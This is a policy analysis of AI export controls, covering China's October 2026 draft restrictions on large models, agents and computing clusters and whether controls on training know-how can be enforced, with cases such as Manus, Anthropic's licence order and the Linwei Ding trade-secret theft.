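China's approach gives ambitious people a reason to leave early. Geopolitechs reads MOFCOM's careful January statement as an attempt to keep technology from leaking out without frightening away companies and talent. The Internet Governance Project notes that some Chinese founders already put their headquarters abroad to reach foreign markets and get advanced chips. Officials had a hold on Manus because its founders had built a product in Beijing before they moved. Future founders may conclude that it is safer to build abroad from the start, for example by hiring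 their first engineer in Singapore.

The lawyer in the Chambers analysis thinks the deterrent is useful. He argues that start-ups draw on China's data, engineers and cheap electricity, and should not then sell the result to a large American company that may want to remove a competitor. But a founder who cannot sell to the highest bidder will find it harder to raise money, so some of the companies the policy is meant to keep in China may never be founded.

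Nor can a travel limit do much about the many leading Chinese researchers who have already settled in the United States.

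## China's October 2026 draft controls on 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding large models, AI agents and computing clusters to the Catalogue. Had such entries existed a year earlier, officials might have used the Catalogue instead of an investment review to stop the Manus sale. Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) lists 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The new entries were a draft, and only a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect that day, so Fortune's headline, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), was premature.

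### The four groups

The ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies across all three fields and restrict the other 26, according to Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) in the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Rong (荣, 2026) goes through most of the AI thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes some of the other entries in English.

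| Group | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service; core technology of models with at least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or abilities in the world's top 10 |
| Agents | High-performing agents made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Planning, teamwork and tool use above set scores; fast decision-making in complex settings |
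| Computing clusters, with chips | None | Fast interconnects, fault tolerance in training, communication scheduling and mixed-hardware methods, for clusters of at least 10,000 accelerator cards; design of advanced AI, flash and memory chips |
| Information processing | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities; voiceprint recognition |

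None of MOFCOM's names for the groups mentions chips. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), puts chip design and cluster technology together as the "computing base". The entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities presumably belong to information processing.

"Core data" is China's legal term for data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests. "Important data" is a lower and much larger class of data that could endanger security, the economy or public health if leaked. Yuyuan Tantian explains that a model's size is irrelevant under these two entries. A small model trained on core data could therefore never leave the country, even if it were much weaker than models anyone can download.

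For a model trained on ordinary data, meeting any one of the three thresholds is enough. The figure of 10²⁶ operations is the one BIS had used in ECCN 4E091, which was still on the American control list that October. The threshold of 2 trillion parameters (the model's weights) catches a different set of models. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, so they take far less computation to train than their size suggests. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active on any one token, and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens:

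6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

That is about an eighth of the computing threshold, but the model's technology would still need a licence because of the model's size.

Rong puts three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong counts it among the world's ten best models, which would be enough by itself to put it on the control list. A lab that kept its next model to 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid the controls could still be covered if the model ranked in the top ten.

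Neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian names the ranking that officials would use. Public leaderboards rank models differently, and a model's position can change within months. The two official reviews for a restricted technology can take 45 working days, so a model could fall out of the top ten while its developer waits for the licence.

The agent entry has the code 266505X, which marks it as a restricted software technology added in 2026. An agent technology falls under it if it meets any one of these conditions:

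- It breaks a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 per cent success on the subtasks.
- It lets at least 60 agents work at once, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes, with at least 85 per cent consistency.
- It handles at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90 per cent of the time, and succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time when it combines three or more.

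The planning threshold is lower than it looks. An agent that succeeds at each subtask 90 per cent of the time finishes a 20-step job only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), assuming independent failures and no second attempts. Customers would be unlikely to pay for an agent that unreliable. Rong thinks the entry could affect office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies transfer the technology abroad or install it there.

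The draft would also cover technology that meets all three of these conditions: it plans 20 steps deep or runs ten agents at once, reacts within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, and beats 90 per cent of people on standard game benchmarks. Rong reads this as a control on military technology, but notes that it may also describe the engines behind game-playing programs from Tencent and NetEase. A studio could still sell its games abroad but would need a licence to sell the engine.

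The prohibited agents have to reach the same scores as the restricted ones. They fall into the stricter category because they were built mainly for a sensitive use, such as running a power grid. BIS makes a similar distinction when it controls technology peculiar to a military aircraft.

The draft's conditions for controlling chip designs include manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below, a threshold Rong considers fairly modest. Chinese firms such as HiSilicon and Cambricon could still export finished chips, but could not freely sell the designs or hand them to a foreign partner in a joint venture.

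### Training methods and training data

The cluster entries are the clearest case of a government proposing to put a training method on an export list. Fault tolerance, which keeps a run going when chips fail, is training know-how even under a narrow definition. The closest entries on the American list cover the "use" of certain computers, which usually excludes advice on operation alone. Once the draft took effect, a Chinese company would need a licence to sell a data-centre firm in Abu Dhabi its software for restarting failed runs on clusters of 10,000 cards or more. An American company could normally make the same sale without a licence.

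It is less clear how far the large-model entry covers a lab's methods. By Rong's account, it restricts the "core technology" of a model above the thresholds, which could well include a secret method for reinforcement learning. But the thresholds apply to the model, and labs usually test new methods on small models first. A method that has only been used to train a model with 30 billion parameters may fall outside the entry until someone uses it on a bigger one. Officials would also have to decide which of a lab's methods are "core", much as BIS would have to decide which are "required".

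Under the draft, a model can be restricted or prohibited because of the data it was trained on, but none of the published descriptions mentions an entry for datasets themselves. The drafters may have thought such an entry unnecessary because China's data-security laws already limit sending important data abroad. Those laws would not normally cover a set of mathematics problems that a Shanghai company wrote to order for a foreign lab. American firms can sell comparable custom training data to Beijing.

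### Registration since 16 October

Until the revised Catalogue takes effect, a company must register on a MOFCOM website before it exports any technology in the draft. The duty applies even to exports that were already under way on 16 October. MOFCOM's announcement lists four situations:

1. The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property.
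2. It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner, or the person who actually controls it, changes to a foreign party.
4. MOFCOM has specifically told the company to register, by a notice or in some other form.

The company has to identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal. One form can cover several technologies going to the same recipient in a single export. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list, according to the official interview in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (华尔街见闻, 2026).

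This is a duty to notify, and the announcement mentions no approval or waiting period. Read literally, it lets a company register and then export a technology that the ministries intend to prohibit, although few companies would risk it. China already required companies to register contracts for unlisted technology, but gave them 60 days to do so. Officials now learn about exports of the listed technologies before they happen, and can use other powers, such as an investment review, if they object.

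The third situation fits the Manus affair well. Manus's founders would have had to report the mid-2025 move to Singapore if their technology met one of the agent conditions and the move put it under a foreign owner. Officials would then have learned of the move months before Meta made an offer. The Fudan Development Institute, a Shanghai think tank quoted by Rong, mockingly calls such moves "going abroad by taking a bath" (a rough translation).

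The first three situations do not clearly cover an engineer who takes a job in Singapore and brings only what she remembers, or a Chinese specialist who advises a foreign lab for a fee, unless the specialist's contract also licenses technology. The gap for paid advice should narrow when the final version takes effect, because the regulations behind the Catalogue count technical services as exports.

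### What the draft leaves free

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the general test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. An online service does not meet that test because the model stays on the company's computers. Chinese labs can therefore keep selling API access to restricted models, along with apps, websites and subscription software, to customers anywhere. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position on API access in June, when it made Anthropic seek a licence for its foreign users. The Chinese exclusion also covers light versions of a model that run on a customer's own device. The AI entries do not cover products made with a listed technology either.

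The ministries would also exclude technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. American practice is largely the same.

For a third class of exports, a company would need a licence but would get it automatically. According to Xie and Huang, this applies when a company releases AI technology as open source, does joint research using resources abroad, builds and runs its own computing centre abroad, has chips made there, or helps write international standards. MOFCOM describes the process as practically "file and export". It also offers automatic licences for lower-risk installations of a model abroad, such as on the company's own overseas cloud.

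An automatic licence places little burden on a company, but the company still has to tell the government what it is about to release, and officials could later make the licence less automatic without adding anything to the list. The concession presumably does not cover prohibited technologies, for which nobody can get a licence. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies may not export them.

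### A paper, an open model and a private installation

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters on ordinary web text and code. It used a cluster of 20,000 accelerator cards and developed a new way to recover from hardware faults.

The lab first publishes a paper on the recovery method. Posting a paper for free does not transfer ownership, license anything or change who controls the lab, so the lab does not appear to need to register. Once the paper is out, its contents are in the public domain, so anyone may explain them to a foreigner. The draft is less clear about the act of publishing, because the exclusion applies to technology that has "already" become public. The final version could remove the doubt by giving papers the same automatic licence as open-source releases. Either way, the lab's unpublished code and its notes on failed attempts remain restricted,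 just as they would remain subject to the EAR in the United States.

Next, the lab posts the model's weights online under an open licence. It should register first, because the model is above the parameter threshold, is not yet public, and could be used abroad under that licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have done this already. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that both had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, which means the process took them at most six days. After the revision takes effect, the lab would apply for an automatic licence instead. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that models already open are outside the controls and that future releases get automatic licences. Under the American entry for weights, a developer could have published without filing anything.

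Finally, a bank in Riyadh asks the lab to install the model on the bank's own servers. If the bank wants the public version, the lab can install it freely because anyone can already download those weights. But banks often want a private version, trained further on financial work. If that version is still above a threshold, installing it would be an export of restricted technology, and the lab would need an ordinary licence under the final rule. Strictly, the lab could not begin substantive negotiations with the bank until officials issued a letter of intent. Until the rule is final, the lab only has to register the deal.

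The lab could serve the bank more easily by running the private version on its own cloud in Saudi Arabia, probably with an automatic licence, or by running it in China and selling access through an API, which requires no technology-export licence. A bank with secrets to protect may reject both options because its data would pass through a Chinese company's computers. Under the draft, Chinese labs could therefore lose some of the customers who care most about controlling their data, unless those customers settle for the open version.

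### From the July consultations to the draft

Chinese officials had considered stricter rules. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in July that MOFCOM was consulting large AI and semiconductor companies. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* said the talks had begun in June and included China's state planning agency, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options then ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the curbs might apply to both open-weight and closed models, and to unreleased versions.

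On open models, the ministries settled near the mild end of that range, probably in part because of pressure from companies. Yuyuan Tantian quotes two Dacheng lawyers who saw an earlier draft and say that officials took up many of the companies' concerns and kept adjusting the AI control points as the industry changed. A state-media account has an incentive to present the process as consultative, but the automatic licences do look like something a lab would ask for. Chinese labs have won users around the world by giving their models away, which a ban on open release would have stopped.

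MOFCOM gives two main reasons for the AI entries. The first is safety. Its spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious entities might obtain AI tools for writing malicious code, and that these tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. The second is to encourage open-source work and international cooperation, which explains the exemptions better than it explains the controls. The ministry also called the revision routine and denied that it targeted any country.

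The safety argument is convincing for malicious code and reasonable for vulnerability discovery. It is a weak reason to require a company to get permission to sell a method for restarting a training run or a memory chip design. Those entries make more sense as protection for technology in which China has caught up or hopes to lead. Cui Fan, the trade law professor who commented on the TikTok and Manus cases, came closer to saying this when he told Global Times that updating the Catalogue can keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

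AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of China's competition with Washington. Rong sees the draft as a bargaining chip for international talks on AI, but puts more weight on Manus and on timing. DeepSeek was raising about 100 billion yuan and Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong, so both would soon have more money and more reason to expand abroad. The State Council's new rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, already governed how Chinese companies move themselves and their shares overseas. The draft would add a list of technologies they need permission to take with them.

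Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's technical thresholds with the American practice of sorting countries into friends and rivals. The contrast is partly fair, since the thresholds are the same wherever the buyer is. But MOFCOM has promised "more convenience and support" for certain exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the registration form includes the destination. Officials will also decide ordinary licences case by case, which gives them plenty of room to treat buyers differently.

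Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries set no date in their announcement for a final version, and the registration duty lasts until it takes effect. The Dacheng lawyers say companies now mostly want clearer operating instructions. Clarifying the top-ten ranking would be a good first step.

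## Whether controls on training know-how can be enforced

Neither the United States nor China is known to have punished anyone under export law for passing on an AI training method. Both governments have mostly acted on models, computing power and company sales.

| Case | What the government controlled | Trigger | Published work exempt? | Staff covered? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2020 list revision (TikTok) | Recommendation technology | Transfer out of China | Free publication not clearly covered | Not for explanations inside China | Sale stalled; ByteDance later licensed the algorithm |
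| US AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Weights of the largest closed models | Export to any country, or release to a foreign person | Yes | Most permanent staff exempt | None |
| US policy statement, May 2025 | Help with training a model | Knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use | No | Yes, if they are US persons | No known case on AI training |
| China's order on Manus, April 2026 | Ownership of an AI business | Foreign purchase | Not relevant | Founders reportedly told not to travel | Meta unwound the purchase |
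| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Use of two named models | Access by any foreign person | Not relevant | Yes, with a partial exemption after two weeks | Both models offline for 18 days; no penalty |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Technology for large models, agents and clusters | Transfer out of China | Yes, once public | Not for explanations inside China | Registration only, so far |

Officials got quick results from Anthropic and Meta because each company had something it could switch off or give back. An engineer cannot give back what she has learned, so a control on know-how has to work before the knowledge spreads. How likely it is to work depends on the route by which the knowledge would spread.

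### Publication

Publication is the easiest route to observe because a paper names its authors, but it usually breaks no rule. The American rules exclude published information, and a licence requirement for papers would raise First Amendment problems. China's draft does not cover public technology either.

Much training know-how has spread through publication. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and their competitors built on it. Chinese labs now publish detailed accounts of their own training methods, and an American rule could not stop them.

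An employee might also post a secret training recipe without the company's consent. The company could sue, and prosecutors might bring charges, but rivals would already have read it.

### Staff who change employers

When an engineer moves from one San Francisco lab to another, export law applies only if she reveals controlled technology to a foreign person. Trade-secret law is more relevant. It protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, including secrets an employee has memorised, but not the employee's general skill and experience. The two are hard to distinguish when a researcher has spent five years learning which training runs fail.

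California makes it even harder for employers to stop employees from taking know-how to a competitor. State law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, and California courts refuse to block a move merely because the employee will inevitably use what they know. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also bars judges from keeping someone out of a job merely because of what they know.

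It is easy to find out where a former employee now works, but hard to tell whether they are using a method they remember. Successful cases usually involve files. Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving car project and later joined Uber, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret, an internal progress report he had downloaded. His years of experience were probably worth far more to Uber than the report.

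Britain allows employers more control. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from working for competitors for up to a year, on full pay. AI changes so much in a year that this may be one of the few ways to make remembered know-how lose its value before a rival gets it. The employer doesn't have to define the secret or prove that the employee used it. But employees can lose up to a year of work in the field, which gives them a reason to avoid such contracts.

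### Conversation and deemed exports

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some AI secrets are worth $100 million and amount to a few lines of code. An engineer could explain one in a sentence. If BIS listed the method, the engineer would need a licence to explain it to a Chinese colleague, but officials would learn of a violation only if someone wrote the explanation down or reported it.

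A deemed-export rule would therefore depend mostly on employers, who can decide which staff attend a meeting or open a folder. BIS would need to check that employers comply, and auditors have criticised its monitoring for more than 20 years. Scott recounts that GAO recommended in 2002 that the Commerce Department monitor whether organisations obey the security conditions in their deemed-export licences. GAO found in 2011 that the department still had no programme to do this, and in 2022 that BIS had not fully assessed the risk of deemed exports at universities. A BIS official told Scott's team that the agency had since carried out all but one of the recommendations from the 2002 and 2022 reports, but the team did not verify this.

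BIS does better with licence paperwork. *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, examined 76 of the 17,801 licences for China that BIS had approved over five years and found none that broke the rules. But BIS still had no programme for checking companies' own controls, a weakness Scott had criticised in 2023. BIS initially declined to write a plan to reduce the risk, but in August 2024 it accepted the report's recommendation and promised more outreach to companies.

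BIS has trouble enforcing controls even on physical goods, where an inspector can visit a machine and see who is using it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined the checks BIS makes in China and Hong Kong after goods arrive. Parker Poe's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026) reports that the audit found BIS was not monitoring some of these checks effectively.

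BIS had 247 positions in export enforcement and had asked Congress for money to hire almost 200 more agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). GAO recommended a long-term plan for matching BIS's staff to its growing workload. Commerce agreed, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and it had no update in May 2026.

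Export-control penalties mostly concern violations other than sharing know-how. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report*. The report's examples include Cadence, which sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. Penalties in deemed-export cases tend to be much smaller. In 2014, Intevac, a Californian maker of manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $115,000 after it let a Russian employee see controlled technology and continued to do so while its licence application was pending.

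Technology sent abroad is easier to trace. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a $2.78 million penalty against a company that sent controlled design documents to an office in Guangzhou and kept employees' emails containing controlled technology on a server in Germany. Investigators could use those records as evidence. A rule on training methods would probably lead to similar cases, with companies fined for careless handling of files while their engineers' conversations go unexamined.

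### Independent rediscovery

No law stops a rival from developing a method on its own. American trade-secret law expressly permits independent discovery, and export law does not cover a method that a foreign lab develops without controlled American technology. This also makes the other routes harder to police, because a lab accused of using a stolen method can claim that it discovered the method itself.

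In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training details secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed similarly on many tests, and published its method. DeepSeek had given the model mathematics and programming problems with answers that software could check, and rewarded it for correct answers.

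This is good evidence that a secret can become known quickly, but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek worked out unaided. OpenAI had announced that large-scale reinforcement learning was behind o1's performance, so every competitor knew which method to investigate. It also suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, although web pages in its training data might have contained some. In any case, a lab that sells a better model cannot hide that the improvement is possible, and knowing this saves a rival from working for months on the wrong idea.

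### Distillation

A rival can use distillation to gain some of a model's ability without knowing how the model was trained, so even a perfectly enforced ban on sharing training methods would not prevent this.

Contract and fraud law can apply to distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, but the Anthropic order left unsettled whether those answers are exports. Distillation is easier to detect than know-how shared in conversation because the questions pass through the provider's computers. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to campaigns by three Chinese labs. The White House has since promised to share intelligence on distillation with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

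Proof is harder because the provider has to connect accounts bought through resellers to a particular lab, and then show that the lab trained on its model's answers. If the lab is in China, an American court can do little to it. Closing accounts is quicker than suing, though the customer can open new ones.

### Theft and the case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that let thousands of chips train a model together. He began copying Google's documents in May 2022, and much of what he took was written training know-how. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen trade secrets covered Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

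According to The Wire China's account of the trial evidence, Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. Pasting removed the author names and folder labels that Google's monitoring software relied on. He uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors charged him over 105 alleged trade secrets.

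While still at Google, he agreed to become chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. In November 2023, he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, with a slide in which he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

Google nearly missed all this. In early December, its security staff noticed 66 uploaded files and questioned Ding by video while he was in China and his intern was swiping his badge at the California office. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and Google closed the matter. Google learned of the rest weeks later, after someone outside the company told it about the Beijing presentation. When the FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

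Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years, compared with 10 for each theft count, but required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026, a jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August but let his theft convictions stand, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he offered to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. Chhabria had ruled earlier that a theft could count as espionage without a government sponsoring it, according to Courthouse News. But he found too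 little evidence of what Ding knew or intended. He wrote that Ding had at most hoped to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

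Export controls would probably have added little. Ding was close to getting a green card in 2020 and had one by the time of the trial. The deemed-export rule stopped applying to him the day he got it. Taking controlled technology to Beijing could still have been illegal, but prosecutors brought no export charge and offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone.

The charges against Ding also did not cover what he remembered. When his Chinese business partner asked about confidentiality in 2022, Ding replied that it applied to Google's documents but not to knowledge, once a person had left the job. His answer oversimplified the law, since a memorised trade secret is still a trade secret, but it roughly predicted what prosecutors could prove.

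It is unclear how much the documents would have helped Ding. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. People with no stake in the trial had similar doubts. One Chinese investment firm turned down his first project because it lacked technical detail, and a recruiter relayed a company's worry that Google's engineers depend on Google's in-house tools. Some training know-how may lose much of its value when one person takes it from the team that produced it.

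On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had invested in Zhisuan; and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The State Department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had first applied that February to a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains.

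An advantage of sanctions is that officials can impose them without taking the company to court, where a case can last years and still fail. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that in July 2026 prosecutors permanently dropped a case against the Chinese state-owned group Pangang that they had begun in 2011. Walter Liew, an American involved in the same affair, had been sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014.

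### The case for guarding algorithmic secrets

The best-known case for protecting know-how is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed a few months earlier. He argued that AI was improving about as much from better methods as from larger clusters. Because labs had stopped publishing their methods, he expected American labs to get years ahead if they could protect them, and he thought such a lead could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By his rough estimate, US chip controls tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs, but methods leaking from American labs offset the increase.

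Aschenbrenner thought the lead mattered mainly for safety. When a model behaves dangerously, a country with a two-year lead has time to slow down, but with a two-month lead it may feel it has to press on.

The theft of a single training method could matter. If the leading labs' effective computing power (the computation they use multiplied by the efficiency of their methods) grows tenfold each year, a stolen method that makes training three times as efficient would move a rival forward by log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48 years, or nearly six months. In six months, a careful lab could run more tests on its next model, and software companies could fix flaws the model had found before attackers had an equally capable model.

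The methods could also reach a developer that takes fewer precautions. A lab that does little safety testing becomes more dangerous with better training methods, and if it publishes its model's weights, nobody can recall them. This risk does not depend on the developer being Chinese, so a rule based on nationality addresses it poorly.

Two of Aschenbrenner's assumptions are open to doubt. The first is that American labs would stay years ahead if they stopped the leaks. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a threefold advantage disappears in just over a year even if nobody steals anything. The second is that the leader would spend its extra time on safety, when it might instead train a larger model.

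Aschenbrenner mainly wanted labs to adopt far stricter security, with the government's help, and his argument did not depend on export licences. Someone can accept everything he wrote about the value of secrets and still think BIS is the wrong body to protect them.

### What the lag of open models can tell

The best open-weight models appear to trail the best closed ones by months, which suggests that secrecy is not holding rivals back for years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores on 3 December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

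These estimates count against a lead of years, at least among released models. The gap to the models that labs keep for themselves may be longer. They do not show how much of the gap is due to know-how. Under the same assumption of tenfold growth, a three-month lag means that the follower has 10^0.25 ≈ 1.8 times less effective computing power. It could have arrived there in very different ways:

- It has equally good methods but 1.8 times less computation.
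- It has as much computation, but its methods are 1.8 times less efficient.
- It has a fifth of the computation, and methods about 2.8 times *more* efficient.

In the third case the follower has the better know-how, so the leader is the one that could gain from a leak. Distillation also complicates this, because a lab can close part of the gap by training on the answers of another company's model. A lab that tunes its model for well-known tests may look closer to the leader than it is, and one that delays a release looks further behind.

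In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far as Kimi. Yet Amazon can buy the best chips and hire from the leading American labs. Being in the United States evidently does not give a company frontier methods, unless Amazon had reasons not to release its best work openly.

A better measure would come from training two models on the same data and chips, one with a lab's secret methods and one with the best published ones. Labs run similar tests to decide which methods to keep, but they have little reason to publish the results.

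### How control could fail or backfire

An opinion piece in Foreign Policy in Focus uses the Anthropic order to argue that governments cannot contain AI the way they contain hardware, because a model is only a file. It also argues that, with GPT-5.5 still available, the order mostly deprived defenders of a good tool.

The argument about files applies even more strongly to a method that can be stated in one sentence. But it overlooks how much a control on know-how depends on the chip controls, and it overstates how tight those controls are. The Next Web mentions a smuggling investigation in Taiwan and criminal charges in the United States over servers sent to China. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, criticises the Commerce Department for restricting some sales to Chinese firms while authorising exports of higher-end chips to China. Each additional chip makes a leaked training method more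 useful to a Chinese lab, so a government serious about controlling know-how would not loosen its chip controls at the same time.

Rediscovery is a more serious problem for a control on methods. If rivals find most methods within months, a licensing system that takes two months to decide an application would burden the lab that first found a method for much of that method's useful life, and would achieve little. The burden would also fall mainly on companies that obey the rules, since someone like Ding, who faked a reference and lied to Google's investigators, would not apply for a licence.

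A rule controlling a secret method would also be hard to write, because BIS would have to describe the method in a public list. A precise description would reveal to foreign labs which method matters, and a vague one would cover much of machine learning. China's draft has already shown competitors which cluster techniques Beijing considers worth protecting. BIS could avoid publishing a description by sending confidential letters to individual labs, but then nobody outside could check whether the restriction was reasonable.

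Rasser also argues that controls could lose American companies customers. American models already cost more than capable Chinese ones, and customers who fear that the US government may suddenly cut them off have another reason to switch. A rule limited to training methods would not affect customers directly, but it could still drive foreign researchers to the rivals it was meant to hold back.

### Security, trade-secret law and silence

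A lab's own security covers more people than export controls do, since it can also stop an American citizen or a green-card holder from copying files. It also avoids the problem of defining which know-how to control, because a lab knows which of its methods are valuable. Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic limits how many people know about each of its important efficiency gains. Restricting information this way slows research. Two teams that cannot see each other's results may repeat the same failed experiment, and a researcher who is told only what she needs may miss a connection that would have led to a new method.

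Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day and still missed most of Ding's copying, which shows that size and money do not guarantee good security. Better monitoring could have caught a laptop in China whose owner's badge was in California, but it would not catch an engineer who remembers the training method.

Trade-secret law punishes theft after it has happened, and a sentence of less than a year will not deter everyone who could earn millions from a stolen method. But the law encourages prevention, since a company that takes no reasonable steps to protect a secret loses the right to sue over it. It applies to thieves of any nationality and requires no licence for ordinary work, so it interferes much less with honest researchers than a deemed-export rule would. It is weaker abroad, where the sanctions on Zhisuan may do more than a prosecution could.

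Labs can also stop publishing. OpenAI left the size, data and training method of GPT-4 out of its 2023 technical report, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers for six months. That delay is as long as the gap Epoch found in cybersecurity, and it needed no government order. But when labs withhold research, academics can't check their claims, and methods that would make every lab's models safer can be withheld too. Withholding a method also works only if nobody else publishes it. After DeepSeek described how it trained R1, other labs could no longer keep that approach secret by withholding their own methods.
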